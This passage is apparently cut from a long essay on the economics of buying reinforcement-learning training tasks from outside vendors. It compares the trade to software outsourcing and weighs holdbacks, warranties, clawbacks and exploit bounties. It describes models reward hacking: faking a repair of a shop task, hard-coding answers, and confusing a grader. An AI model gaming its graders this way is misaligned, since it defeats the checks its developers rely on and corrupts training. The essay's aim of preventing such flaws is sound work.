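| Option | What the vendor gets | What the lab reveals | Status |
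|---|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Common types of flaw | Almost nothing | In use |
| Coded defect report | The task and its type of flaw | That it examined the task | Possible; labs may do it privately |
| Redacted trajectory | The steps that fooled the grader | A little of the model's behaviour | Possible; labs may do it privately |
| Shared older model | A way to search for flaws before delivery | An outdated model | Possible; vendors already test with other models |
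| Vendor staff inside the lab | Most of what the lab knows | A great deal, to a few people | Possible; there is a proposal for independent auditors |

Auriel W's posts, for example, offer general guidance. Their advice includes making an environment stop with an error as soon as something breaks, because losing one attempt is better than corrupting it, and testing the environment under realistic load. Any vendor can follow this advice without learning anything about a particular lab. But a vendor can't use it to find out which 50 of its 500 tasks have gaps in their tests.

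A coded report could do that in one line, with the task's number and a code for, say, "solution visible in the repository history". The lab could hold its reports for a few months and mix flaws found in its own inspections with those found in training, so that the vendor couldn't tell which tasks the model had exploited. Codes work well for familiar flaws that a vendor can find once it knows where to look, but they would be little help with unusual ones, such as the one in *Gaia2* that let an agent confuse its grader with complicated code. Labs and vendors would also have to agree on what the codes mean. A reader of Auriel W's post compared the two sides to people speaking different languages and asked whether the field would develop common standards, as the internet did.

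For unusual flaws, the lab could cut the trajectory down to what the grader received. In the shop task this is the single line with the expected total and the test results, perhaps a hundred tokens out of 500,000. If that still seems too revealing, the lab can describe the trick to a public model, have it write the fake repair, and send the vendor the result. The vendor gets a working exploit that contains none of the unreleased model's output. Someone at the lab still has to do this for each flaw, and the lab has to trust the vendor not to publish the exploit.

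If a lab shares an older model with a vendor, the vendor, rather than the lab, can search the tasks for shortcuts. This search can miss some, because newer models find more shortcuts, as Rajan's comparison of two Claude models showed.

Vendors can partly replace the lab's feedback by training an open model themselves. In a guide from September 2026, Mercor reported training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,928 tasks that its specialists had prepared, according to EconoTimes. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. A vendor that does this has every trajectory and can look for shortcuts that became common during training, which ten trial rollouts would rarely show. But the vendor has to pay for the compute, and the customer's model may find other shortcuts.

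Vendor staff would learn the most by working inside the lab, where they could read trajectories and repair graders on the lab's own computers, so the records would not have to be sent anywhere. But they would remember what they had read when they returned to a company that serves the lab's competitors. The lab would also depend on how well the vendor screens its employees, and Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) suggests that this screening can fail badly.

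CMLKevin and Sun propose sending independent auditors instead. Their team, which grew out of an AI safety community in China, wants to work inside Chinese labs to find and fix broken environments from outside vendors. They say the labs assign too few people to this work because managers prefer to have senior researchers improve capabilities and are unwilling to accept delays. They estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction.

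Auditors who worked in several labs could recognise a fault that one vendor had sold to all those labs, and they would have no tasks of their own to sell. They would also know the secrets of several competitors, so each lab would have to trust them more than it trusts a single vendor. CMLKevin and Sun plan to publish regular reports on the failures they find, which could help vendors that no lab talks to. Those reports would have to explain how a type of flaw arises without printing a working exploit, because the exploit could end up in future training data.

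## What does software outsourcing teach about buying hidden quality?

Companies have bought custom software from outside developers for decades, and they face much the same problem as a lab. A company that orders a payroll program can count its features and check the delivery date, but it may discover the faults only when it starts using the program to pay people. Gopal and Koka (2009) explain in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance* why a contract can't prevent this. Nobody can predict how the customer's requirements, the technology and the team's experience will interact, so it is hard to set quality targets in advance or measure quality accurately afterwards. Projects also differ too much for easy comparison.

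The same is true of the task about the online shop's discount bug. A lab can demand tests that reject wrong repairs, but it can't list every wrong repair a model might try.

### How software buyers protect themselves

With staged acceptance, the buyer divides a project into stages and tests each one before paying for it. The payroll developer might first deliver a version that calculates salaries for one department. If that version gets overtime wrong, the developer can correct the calculation before building the rest of the program on it. Before the last payment, the buyer runs agreed tests, such as reproducing last month's payslips.

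Many contracts add a warranty period, perhaps 90 days, during which the developer repairs reported faults for free. For important systems, the buyer may also hire an independent verification team to review the design and test the program. This team reports to the buyer and loses nothing if its findings delay delivery.

Process certificates help a buyer choose a developer. ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for quality management, and the Capability Maturity Model grades software developers on five levels. Assessors for both examine how a company works rather than whether a particular program is sound.

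Buyers also choose how to pay. Under a fixed-price contract, the developer gets an agreed sum for development, testing and maintenance. Under a time-and-materials contract, the buyer also reimburses the developer's effort, and so has to monitor it, as Huang, Hu and colleagues (2021) write in *The Power of Renegotiation and Monitoring in Software Outsourcing*. Suppose a developer charges $50 an hour and expects a program to take 1,000 hours, but it takes 1,300. With a fixed price of $50,000, the developer works the extra 300 hours unpaid. With time and materials, the buyer pays another $15,000 for them.

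Neither time-and-materials nor fixed-price contracts settle everything in advance. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that customers and vendors renegotiate about 75% of outsourcing relationships. British Columbia's health ministry expected to pay IBM $16.2 million under a time-and-materials contract. The two sides later renegotiated the completion date and the repair of defects, and the price rose to $73.5 million for much more work. The Scottish Police Authority renegotiated the testing time in its fixed-price contract with Accenture and ended the contract within a year.

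### Who pays when a project runs over

When a software project costs more than planned, the developer can blame the customer's changing requirements and the customer can blame the developer's poor work. Banerjee and Duflo (2000) used data on 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms to study how the firms and their customers dealt with this problem, in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*.

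Olken (2008) explains Banerjee and Duflo's reasoning in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*. A fixed price protects the customer from a bad developer, but it leaves the developer with all the risk and tempts the customer to misbehave, for example by demanding extra work. Developers therefore prefer time-and-materials contracts, but customers agree to them only if the developer has a good reputation. Banerjee and Duflo expected older firms to get such contracts more often, because bad firms win no repeat business and close. They expected the same of firms working for a repeat customer or for their own parent company.

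The results for age fit this reasoning. Young firms were less likely to work on time and materials, with a coefficient of −0.69 in an ordered probit, a statistical model for ranked outcomes. That would lower a 50% chance of such a contract to about 25%. Young firms also paid a larger share of overruns, by roughly 15 percentage points. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, later summarised the lesson that in markets where information is scarce and legal penalties are weak, a reputation for reliability helps a firm negotiate contracts in which it bears less of the risk of overruns.

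However, both sides can see an overrun, even if they disagree about its cause. The study is therefore about who pays for a known problem, not whether trusted firms leave fewer hidden faults. This distinction matters for training tasks because a fixed price per task makes the vendor pay for overruns but not for hidden faults. If a task takes 14 hours of expert time instead of 10, the vendor loses $600 at $150 an hour. If the tests have a gap, the lab bears the loss unless it finds the gap and makes the vendor pay.

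### Does a fixed price lead to better software?

Under the multitask model, we would expect a fixed-price vendor to save on whatever the buyer can't see. *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (Gopal and Koka, 2010) argues the opposite for software, using data on 100 projects by a leading Indian vendor. Gopal and Koka reason that the vendor loses most from a badly run project when the price is fixed, so it assigns better-trained people to those projects, and quality rises. The data supported their broader claim that the causes of quality, and the profit a vendor makes from it, depend on the type of contract. They expected better work to raise profit margins only under fixed prices.

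The two arguments are compatible if careful work saves the developer money later. A developer who gets a payroll program's overtime rules right doesn't have to rewrite the program when the acceptance tests fail, or repair it for free during maintenance. In the multitask model, one kind of effort then makes the other easier. A task vendor saves nothing by spending four hours looking for shortcuts, because the lab won't send a task back over a shortcut it doesn't notice.

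Customers and vendors also don't choose contracts at random, which weakens the comparison between contract types. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, a study of 93 projects at an Indian vendor, found that uncertain requirements, team size and staff shortages helped explain the choice. If projects with clear requirements tend to get fixed prices, fixed-price projects may have better quality partly because they are easier.

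Trust between the two companies can also help one more than the other. Gopal and Koka (2009) studied relational governance, which means relying on trust, flexibility and the prospect of future work in addition to the written contract, in 105 projects by one vendor. It raised quality only in time-and-materials contracts, where the customer bears more risk. In fixed-price contracts, it raised only the vendor's profit. Similarly, when a lab pays per task, a friendly relationship could bring the vendor clearer instructions and fewer disputes without leading it to check the graders more carefully.

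Vendors may have another reason to like fixed prices. According to Huang and colleagues, *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* (Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan, 2008) found that vendors prefer fixed prices for larger, longer projects because these contracts let them earn more from knowing things the customer doesn't. Earlier research had found that offshore vendors earn more on average under time and materials. If the vendor in Foody's example knows that a task takes six hours instead of ten, its profit at a price of $2,000 rises from $500 to $1,100. The lab can't tell whether the vendor saved those four hours through efficiency or by skipping the search for shortcuts.

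### What contract theory recommends

*Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing* (Dey, Fan and Zhang, 2010) compares fixed-price, time-and-materials and profit-sharing contracts in a mathematical model that includes the developer's effort, the quality and timing of delivery, and support after delivery. Fixed-price contracts are often appropriate for simple software with a short development time, even though they are relatively inefficient. Time-and-materials contracts work well for more complex projects if the buyer can audit the work efficiently and effectively. Profit-sharing contracts are useful when the developer has more bargaining power.

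The model's most striking result is that quality-level agreements, which tie payment to the quality of the finished system, can achieve the first-best outcome. This is the outcome the two sides would reach if they could observe everything and had the same aims.

For the payroll program, a buyer could tie payment to the share of payslips that are correct. A lab would need an equally good measure of reward integrity, and the obvious candidates are poor. Paying by pass rate would reward vendors for hackable tasks. Paying by the model's improvement would require many training runs to separate one vendor's contribution from chance. The lab could pay for each task in a random sample that withstands a specified attack, but the vendor would then have reason to block that attack and ignore others. The first-best result shows how valuable a good measure would be, but it doesn't explain how to obtain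 one.

The same model implies that a time-and-materials contract is realistic only if the lab can audit the contractor's search for shortcuts. A timesheet doesn't show how hard the contractor tried, so the lab could ask for a record of every attempted exploit and its score, then rerun a sample. This would help the lab tell a serious search from a superficial one, though it wouldn't reveal attacks the contractor never thought of.

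Huang and colleagues add renegotiation to the choice by letting the buyer and the developer adjust the testing time once the system exists and they know more about it. In their model, a developer that expects to share the gains puts more effort into the system beforehand. A developer with little bargaining power would get only a small share, so the buyer should also monitor its effort if monitoring is cheap.

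Most environment vendors are small companies selling to a few large labs, so they probably have little bargaining power. A lab that promises to discuss extra checking after delivery can't expect that promise alone to make such a vendor careful. The discussion may still help the lab, because if the first 50 tasks in an order have many gaps, it can buy more checking for the remaining 450.

### What certificates told software buyers

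Rathinam (2004), in *Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations*, used data on 48 contracts from firms in an Indian technology park. Like Arora and colleagues (1999), Rathinam treated a quality certificate, which a third of the sample had, as part of a firm's reputation. Rathinam argues that a certificate helps a buyer find technically capable firms but doesn't show which of them will behave well when nobody is watching. To judge that, buyers look at a firm's age and how long they have worked with it.

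The contracts were short, averaging just under six pages. The two sides later revised the hours or the cost in more than half the cases, by about 5% on average, and none reported a dispute. Rathinam concludes that firms rely more on certificates and repeated business than on courts. The study covers only 48 contracts from one location, so it can't show that certified firms wrote better software. Firms with serious disputes may also have been less willing to take part.

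A process certificate would help a lab that knows nothing about a new vendor. An assessor could confirm that the vendor records who wrote each task, has a second person review every grader, and rechecks related tasks after finding a flaw. But the reviewer could still approve the shop task's tests after only a glance. Certifying individual tasks would be a different and much more expensive service.

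### Why models don't complain about bugs

When a payroll program underpays people, they complain, so the more people use it, the more likely someone is to report the fault. When the shop task's tests have a gap, the model exploits it and the lab sees a higher score. As the task is used more, the gap does more harm, but nobody complains.

This difference applies only to graders that are too easy to satisfy. Crashes and overly strict tests resemble ordinary software bugs because they lower the scores, which gives some warning. A hackable grader is closer to a security hole in a bank's website, which thieves exploit quietly until it is fixed. Software companies look for such holes by hiring people to break in and paying outsiders to report weaknesses, rather than waiting for customers to report them. The attacks on graders by Rajan and by Zeng and colleagues follow the same approach.

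Damage from a faulty training task is also harder to repair than damage from faulty software. Once the payroll developer fixes the overtime calculation, every later payslip is right, and the company can pay its employees what it still owes them. When a vendor fixes the shop task, the lab can grade future attempts correctly, but training on the faulty version has already changed the model's weights. Further training with the corrected tests might weaken the habit of hard-coding answers, but the lab can't count on it, especially if the model has also learned to hard-code on other tasks.

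The lab could return to a version of the model saved before the habit appeared, but it would have to repeat the training since that point. At Mechanize's projected cost, one run on 10,000 tasks comes to $4.8 million. If the habit appears a fifth of the way through and the lab notices it at four fifths, going back wastes 60% of the run, or about $2.9 million.

Because late repairs are so expensive, labs should test longer than software buyers do. Huang and colleagues write that too little testing leaves serious bugs in the system, while too much is costly and delays the release. Suppose a product contains 40 faults, each week of testing finds a fifth of the remaining faults, and a week costs $20,000. If each fault that escapes costs $4,000, the first week saves $32,000, the second $25,600 and the third about $20,500. A fourth week would save only about $16,400, so the buyer should stop after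 three weeks, with about 20 faults left. If each escaped fault costs $10,000, the buyer should stop after seven weeks, with about eight left.

Labs have one advantage over most software buyers because they can drop one bad task from an order of 500 and still use the rest. A company that finds a fault in its payroll program's overtime calculation can't just delete it, because it still has to calculate overtime.

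### Which tools work for training tasks

Auriel W argues that building environments is as much a software engineering problem as a research problem. Researchers learn a lot about algorithms but too little about writing reliable software, according to Auriel W, so they should learn from the engineers who run their company's systems. For example, if the real product handles 200 requests per second, the environment should handle the same load without errors. Its data should include the typing mistakes and missing fields that real customers produce. It should also offer the model the same actions as the real product, because otherwise the model may learn to rely on a button that doesn't exist outside training.

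A vendor can turn all of these requirements into acceptance tests, which would prevent many of the failures that Auriel W describes. The tests would not prevent reward hacking in the shop task, where the software works as the vendor intended. The lab needs security testing methods for that defect.

Staged acceptance works well for both kinds of defect. On an order of 500 tasks at $2,000 each, the lab could accept and pay for 50 before the vendor makes the rest. If the vendor has left the developers' later commits in every repository, the lab risks $100,000 instead of $1 million, and the vendor can prepare the other 450 repositories correctly. The lab could also do a practice run on the first 50 tasks to search for exploits, which would cost $24,000 at $480 per task. It would still need to search the other 450 for gaps in the tests of individual tasks.

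Independent verification makes more sense for environments than for single tasks. If a lab spends 10% of the price on verification, a $2,000 task gets $200, which buys 80 minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour. Looking for shortcuts takes four hours. A $300,000 copy of a product like Slack gets $30,000, or 200 hours, and every task that uses the environment benefits. The verifiers could spend those hours on the parts that many graders share, such as the code that resets the database or decides whether a message was sent.

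Free repairs during a warranty period are useful for crashes and missing files, which the lab is likely to notice before the warranty ends. The contract should also name the model and the number of attempts used in the acceptance test. Otherwise, when a newer model finds a shortcut, the lab can say the task was always defective, and the vendor can say the lab changed how it used the task. Indian developers and their customers argued in the same way over who had caused an overrun.

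## Can reputation and contract terms make vendors bear the cost of hidden defects?

A lab that finds a gap in a vendor's tests can stop buying from that vendor or recover money under the contract. Either threat can make a vendor more careful, but only if, while still writing the tasks, the vendor expects to lose more from skipping the checks than it saves.

### When does honest work pay?

Suppose a vendor sells a lab 500 tasks a quarter. If it spends four expert hours looking for shortcuts in each task, it earns a profit of $400 a task, or $200,000 a quarter. Skipping the search on one quarter's tasks saves $600 a task, or $300,000. The lab has a 50% chance of discovering this two quarters later, and if it does, it never orders again.

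The vendor values a dollar of next quarter's profit at 90 cents today, which means its quarterly discount factor is 0.9. Its expected loss from skimping is

0.5 × 0.9² × $200,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $810,000.

The 0.5 is the chance of discovery, the 0.9² accounts for the two-quarter delay, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 adds up the profits of all later quarters. The loss is far more than $300,000, so the vendor does the checks. If the vendor instead skimped on every batch until the lab noticed, it could expect to earn about $1.32 million in today's money, compared with $2 million from honest work.

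Suppose the vendor has only a 60% chance each quarter of staying in business. A dollar of next quarter's profit is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 dollars today, and the expected loss falls to about $63,000. Skimping on one batch becomes more profitable than honest work. Skimping until the lab notices is more profitable still, worth about $870,000 today compared with $435,000 for honest work.

The table shows how the loss changes with the vendor's prospects and how much profit per task would keep the vendor honest on a single batch.

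| Chance of surviving each quarter | Expected loss from skimping | Profit per task needed if the lab notices half the time | Profit per task needed if it notices one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $810,000 | $148 | $741 |
| 90% | $345,000 | $348 | $1,738 |
| 80% | $185,000 | $648 | $3,241 |
| 60% | $63,000 | $1,893 | $9,465 |

With a profit of $400 a task, the threat of losing future orders works only if the vendor has at least an 88% chance of surviving each quarter, or about 60% a year. Nobody has published survival rates for environment vendors, but there are reasons to think many of them can't count on that. Sacra's *Customer Insourcing Threatens Datacurve* warns that a few labs could remove a large share of that vendor's demand at once by deciding to build instead of buy. andersonbcdefg's *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup* compares environment makers to the crowdworkers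 whom labs stopped needing after 2023. The threat can also fail when the vendor stays in business, if the lab would probably have stopped ordering anyway.

### Why careful vendors need a premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of repeat business can keep sellers honest without court enforcement. They found that it can't if competition pushes the price down to the cost of good work. A seller at that price makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the minimum quality that they can verify themselves. To get better quality, they have to pay a premium large enough that a seller would lose more in future profits by cheating than it would gain.

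Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived a formula for the price:

price = cost of good work + r × (cost of good work − cost of minimum work).

Here r is the interest rate for one period, and buyers discover the quality one period after the sale. With a discount factor of 0.9, r is 11% a quarter. If good work costs $600 more than minimum work, the premium is $67 a task. If discovery takes two quarters, the premium rises to $141, because the vendor can skimp on two batches before the lab finds out about the first. Shapiro shows that infrequent production, slowly changing reputations and qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase have the same effect as a higher r. Hackable graders are especially hard to detect, so the premium for checking them may have to be much larger than in these examples.

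A vendor saves less by skimping if the lab can check some of the work itself. If the lab's tests force the vendor to do half of the $600 of checking, skipping the rest saves only $300, and the premium halves. Inspection can therefore help reputation deter skimping even when it misses many flaws.

It is unclear whether labs pay such a premium. Erdil and colleagues expected them to pay far more for quality, but a high price isn't a premium if the work costs the vendor just as much. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, which would be $660 on a $2,000 task. That is more than a secure vendor needs if labs notice skimping half the time. However, the margin is an average over all of Mercor's products and doesn't subtract the cost of its own staff.

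At least one large buyer may be pushing prices down. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic probably wants many vendors so that their products become interchangeable and some types of environment get cheaper. They add that a lively market attracts investors, who then subsidise the vendors' costs. Lower prices save Anthropic money on tasks whose quality it can verify. On tasks with hidden defects, they also remove the profit a vendor would fear losing if its defects were discovered.

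#### Newcomers and quick exits

In Shapiro's model, a new firm can charge only the price of minimum-quality work until buyers have seen what it produces. A careful newcomer therefore loses money at first and recovers the loss later through the premium. If newcomers could charge the full price at once, some would sell bad work for one period and leave, a strategy Shapiro calls "fly-by-night".

Labs may have made that strategy attractive. andersonbcdefg writes that labs regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, for copies of business applications, and jokes that a lone researcher could earn a million and retire at 35. According to The Information, a few contracts can take a startup from nothing to $10 million in annualised revenue fairly quickly. A lab could make the strategy less attractive by starting every new vendor with a small, cheap order and raising the price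 only after training on those tasks. Careful vendors would then need enough money to survive the first orders, which would favour those with rich investors.

#### What a vendor stands to lose

Klein and Leffler also argue that a firm is more trustworthy if it has invested in things it can't resell. Suppose a vendor spends $300,000 on a copy of Slack that works only with one lab's software and could be sold elsewhere for only $50,000. If the lab drops the vendor, the vendor loses $250,000. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic requires vendors in most fields to build for particular sandbox frameworks (the software that isolates an environment). Anthropic probably does this to make many vendors easier to manage, but the requirement can also tie a vendor's investment to Anthropic.

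A high valuation can work the same way, because it rests on orders that investors still expect. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet reached a valuation of $750 million. A scandal that lowered it by 1% would cost the owners $7.5 million, or 25 times what the vendor in the example saves by skimping on a batch. Such a vendor has a strong reason to avoid a scandal, but less reason to worry about flaws that no lab will trace to it.

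#### When labs don't compare notes

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers freely share what they know, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them. That firm also can't return to the industry under a new name. Neither assumption holds in the market for AI training tasks, because labs keep their findings to themselves and the founders of a small vendor can start another company.

Suppose the vendor sells the same 500 tasks to four labs and earns $50,000 a quarter from each. Each lab independently has a 50% chance of noticing that the vendor skimped. If the labs don't talk, each one that notices withdraws only its own orders, and the expected loss is still $810,000. If they do talk, all four leave as soon as one notices. There is a 94% chance that at least one will, so the expected loss rises to about $1.52 million. Even if the labs talk, the vendor with a 60% chance of surviving each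 quarter would not be deterred, because its expected loss would be about $119,000.

Even within a lab, one team may not hear about defects that another team found in a vendor's tasks. The Information reports that individual teams or researchers often sign their own contracts, though at firms such as OpenAI a central data team manages the vendors. Labs can't learn which vendors to avoid from public complaints such as Auriel W's, because those are about vendors in general.

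### How large would a holdback have to be?

A contract can penalize a vendor for defects even if the vendor doesn't expect further orders. With a holdback, the lab keeps part of the price until a set period has passed without a proven defect. Let h be the holdback on each task and c the amount the vendor saves by skipping the checks. The true detection rate p is the chance that the lab proves a defect in a task the vendor didn't check. The false-claim rate f is the chance that the lab wins a defect claim over a task the vendor did check.

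A vendor that does the checks spends c and expects to lose f × h. A vendor that skips them expects to lose p × h. Doing the checks is therefore the better choice if

h(p − f) ≥ c.

With c = $600, p = 0.3 and f = 0.05, the holdback must be at least $600 / 0.25 = $2,400, which is more than most tasks cost.

| True detection rate (p) | False-claim rate (f) | Smallest holdback that works |
|---|---|---|
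| 10% | 5% | $12,000 |
| 30% | 15% | $4,000 |
| 30% | 5% | $2,400 |
| 30% | 0% | $2,000 |
| 50% | 5% | $1,333 |
| 80% | 5% | $800 |

To hold $2,400 on a $2,000 task, a lab would pay nothing at delivery and ask the vendor for a $400 deposit. If the work cost $1,600, the vendor would have $2,000 tied up in each task, or $1 million in a batch of 500. A small company could hardly finance that for long. An honest vendor would also lose an average of $120 a task to false claims and would have to raise its price to cover the loss.

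The lab can use a much smaller holdback if it judges the whole batch, because a vendor that skimps usually does so on many tasks at once. Suppose 10% of a careful vendor's tasks are hackable and 70% of a careless vendor's. A reviewer who spots 35% of flaws examines 30 random tasks from the batch of 500, and the lab keeps the holdback if the reviewer finds four or more hackable tasks. A careful vendor then loses the holdback 2% of the time and a careless one 96% of the time. Skimping saves the vendor $300,000 but raises its chance of losing the holdback by 94 percentage points, so a holdback of about $320,000 is enough to make skimping unprofitable. That is $640 a task instead of $2,400, and the review costs $18,000.

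Under this rule, a vendor can still profit by skimping on a few tasks. Skipping the checks on only 50 of the 500 tasks saves it $30,000 and adds about $21,000 to its expected loss. A lab could instead charge the vendor a smaller amount for every flaw the reviewer finds, so that each additional bad task adds to the loss.

Batch holdbacks also require a large difference in quality between careful and careless work. If the checks cut the hackable share only from 10% to 2%, the same reviewer would find at least two flaws in 28% of the careless batches and 2% of the careful ones. The holdback on a $1 million order would then have to be about $1.15 million, more than the order itself. But the lab may not want to pay for the checks then, since they cost $300,000 and remove 40 hackable tasks, or $7,500 per task removed.

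No lab or vendor has published a contract with a holdback for training tasks.

### Warranties and repair duties

A warranty can promise a refund as well as free repairs. The holdback condition then applies with the refund in place of h. At the same detection and false-claim rates, a full refund of $2,000 would be slightly too small to deter the vendor.

Labs could demand more generous warranties, but if the seller covers every failure, the buyer has less reason to be careful. Cooper and Ross (1985) study this problem in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, for products whose performance depends on both the seller's work and the buyer's behaviour. It helps explain why warranties usually cover only part of the loss. A lab can likewise make a shortcut more likely by giving the environment internet access or by training a model already inclined to cheat. If the vendor had to pay for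 every exploit, the lab would have less reason to watch the training run and pull bad tasks early.

*An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) extends this argument to explain why warranty coverage usually declines with time and ends long before the product wears out. For the shop task, a lab and a vendor could agree on a full refund for exploits the lab reports in the first quarter and a half refund for those it reports in the second. The lab would then have a reason to look early, when a report can still save compute.

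A short warranty, however, lets the seller save money on parts that fail after it ends. Shapiro gives the example of a washing machine that should last ten years but is guaranteed for one. Labs reuse copies of websites for later models, so a flaw may first matter after the warranty has ended.

Vendors also have reason to fear that a lab will invent defects to get its money back. Cooper and Ross model how buyers treat a product, not false claims, but the vendor is in a similar position because it can't see what happens in the lab. The contract can reduce this fear by requiring the lab to supply an exploit that the vendor can rerun on the files it delivered. If a fake repair of the shop task passes the tests while the discount bug is still there, the vendor has little to dispute.

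Requiring such proof protects honest vendors without making the threat much stronger. Suppose it lowers the false-claim rate from 5% to 1%, but also lowers the detection rate from 30% to 25% because the lab can't reproduce every flaw it suspects. The smallest effective holdback rises slightly, to $2,500. But a careful vendor's expected loss falls from $120 to $25 a task, so it has less reason to refuse the contract or raise its price.

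The lab and vendor may also dispute who caused a proven defect. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) describes the same disagreement in AI contracts generally. Customers want performance commitments and meaningful remedies, while vendors avoid guaranteeing results and want exceptions for customers' inputs, changes and misuse. The law firm's compromise makes the vendor responsible for meeting the specification and testing its work properly, and the customer responsible for risks that come from how it uses the result. The vendor would then be responsible for a gap in the shop task's tests, while the lab would be responsible if the model downloaded a repair because the lab had opened the environment to the internet.

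Vendors accept repair duties more easily because they cost less, but the low cost also makes them a weak deterrent. If fixing a task takes two hours and costs $300, and the lab proves a defect in 30% of unchecked tasks, skipping the checks saves the vendor $600 a task and adds an average of $90 in repairs. The lab should therefore require the vendor to do more than repair the task it complained about. If the contract obliges the vendor to recheck all 500 tasks when the lab finds four flaws in the sample of 30, the vendor faces a 96% chance of having to do the $300,000 of work it skipped. This removes nearly all the gain from skimping. The lab also gets better tasks for its next model, although the repairs can't undo what the current model has learned.

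Vendors will object that one careless contractor could trigger an enormous bill. The repair duty can be narrower if the vendor can show who wrote each task, because it can then start with that contractor's work. seanzcai recommends that data companies give customers audit-like reports on where their data comes from and how they checked it. It is not public whether any vendor of training tasks has accepted a repair duty or a warranty against reward hacking.

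### Clawbacks from companies with little money

A clawback lets a lab that has paid in full demand its money back. Unlike a holdback, it doesn't leave the vendor short of cash while the vendor is paying its experts. But by the time a flaw appears, the vendor may have spent the money or gone out of business.

If the vendor has a 60% chance of surviving each quarter, it has a 36% chance of surviving the two quarters after delivery. A clawback would then have to be almost three times as large as a holdback to have the same effect, or about $6,700 a task instead of $2,400. A clawback that large might itself bankrupt the vendor. The vendor also can't lose more than it owns, so if it has $500,000 left, a claim for $3 million deters it no more than a claim for $500,000.

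This limit matters most for claims that include the damage to the model. A lab that has to spend $2.9 million on compute to repeat part of a run can't recover that money from a startup with fewer than 20 employees. Suing may not be worthwhile even for smaller sums. Klein and Leffler point out that it can be expensive to specify what a seller promised in a warranty and to litigate over it.

The lab could instead subtract the clawback from its next payment, as long as it is still buying from the vendor. It could also ask the vendor to buy insurance. This would ensure that the money was available, but the vendor would have less reason to be careful unless its premium rose after each claim. Large vendors can cover more of the cost themselves. Sacra estimates Mercor's revenue at $3 billion a year, or about $1 million every three hours. Clawbacks may therefore suit the largest vendors, while holdbacks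 may suit those that might disappear, provided the lab pays them enough in advance to finish the work. There are no public reports of a lab recovering money from a vendor by either method.

### Paying for measured gains

Labs could avoid arguing about individual defects by paying vendors according to how much their data improves the model. MacLeod, reviewing research on incomplete contracts, concludes that the threat to stop buying is generally not the most efficient informal arrangement, and that performance pay can often increase total output. The nearest public example in this market is from Surge AI, which advertises an offer to let selected labs train on its data first and pay only if it helps. Surge has not published how many labs accept the offer or how they measure the gain.

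The vendor's main objection to being paid by measured gain is that the gain depends on the lab's own training. Suppose a lab promises $1 million for 500 tasks that should raise a benchmark score by 0.3 points, and pays in proportion to the measured gain. If identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the lab compares one run with the tasks and one without, chance alone gives the payment a standard deviation of about $2.4 million. With 44 runs of each kind, it would still be about $355,000. The vendor could also lose money because of decisions it had no part in, such as the lab using the tasks for only a few rounds or mixing them with another vendor's tasks that teach the same skill.

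The lab and the vendor could agree in advance on an open model, a training recipe, a number of runs and a private test, and base the payment on the result. It also helps if the lab pays most of the price at delivery and only a bonus for the gain in the test score. If the vendor supplies a large share of the tasks in one field, their effect on the score may be several points, and chance matters much less.

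But if hard-coding also works on the agreed test, the vendor would earn a bonus for tasks that teach the model to hard-code. The lab would need to subtract the passes that the model got by cheating, and finding them requires tests that the vendor didn't write and hasn't seen.

### Bounties for exploits

A bounty rewards someone other than the vendor for finding a flaw. Security researchers have worked this way for years. The lab needs to pay only when someone demonstrates a working exploit.

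The right size for a bounty depends on how good the tasks already are. Suppose a freelance reviewer wants $600 for spending four hours on a task and spots 35% of flaws. If 70% of the tasks are hackable, the reviewer finds an exploit in about a quarter of them, so a bounty of $2,450 makes the search worthwhile. If 10% are hackable, the bounty has to be about $17,100. A lab could offer less if reviewers used models to reduce the cost of searching, but the lab could then find those exploits itself.

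If the lab charges the bounty to the vendor, the bounty works like a holdback. With a $3,000 bounty, reviewers would search the tasks of a vendor they thought was careless and ignore those of one they trusted. The trusted vendor could stop checking its tasks without much risk, at least for a while. The lab can prevent this by also paying reviewers a fixed fee to attack a few randomly chosen tasks from every vendor.

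Vendors' more serious objection is that bounties invite fraud. A contractor could leave a gap in the shop task's tests, tell a friend where it is and share the $3,000. The lab or vendor could exclude people with ties to the vendor, refuse to pay twice for the same kind of gap and withhold the writer's fee for a defective task, but none of these rules would stop every such arrangement. Outsiders would also see the tasks, which reveal something about the lab's plans, so the lab would have to choose a small group and bind it to secrecy.

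No lab or vendor has publicly offered a bounty for finding exploits in purchased training tasks. The closest documented schemes are Prime Intellect's bounties for building environments, which Barber and Denain mention, and one described in *Quality Assurance*, a guide from the AI evaluation organisation METR. Under METR's scheme, a task's author can share its bounty with the tester who works through the task and answers review questions. A tester paid this way gains nothing from a planted flaw, but has no special reason to search hard for a real one.

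### Long-term deals that no court enforces

A lab often has evidence that would not convince a judge. A reward curve may jump suspiciously, or three researchers may agree that a vendor's graders are getting worse. The lab can still use this evidence if it promises a bonus for good work and decides for itself whether the vendor has earned it. Economists call this informal arrangement a relational contract, and *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Jonathan Levin, 2003) is a standard analysis of how to design one.

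The vendor has to believe that the lab will pay the bonus. No court will enforce that promise, so it is credible only if keeping it is worth more to the lab than the money saved by not paying. As Halac (2012) explains in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, the value of the relationship limits what each side can credibly promise.

Suppose that working with this vendor is worth $150,000 a quarter more to the lab than working with the next best one. If the relationship continues and the lab has the same discount factor of 0.9, its future value is

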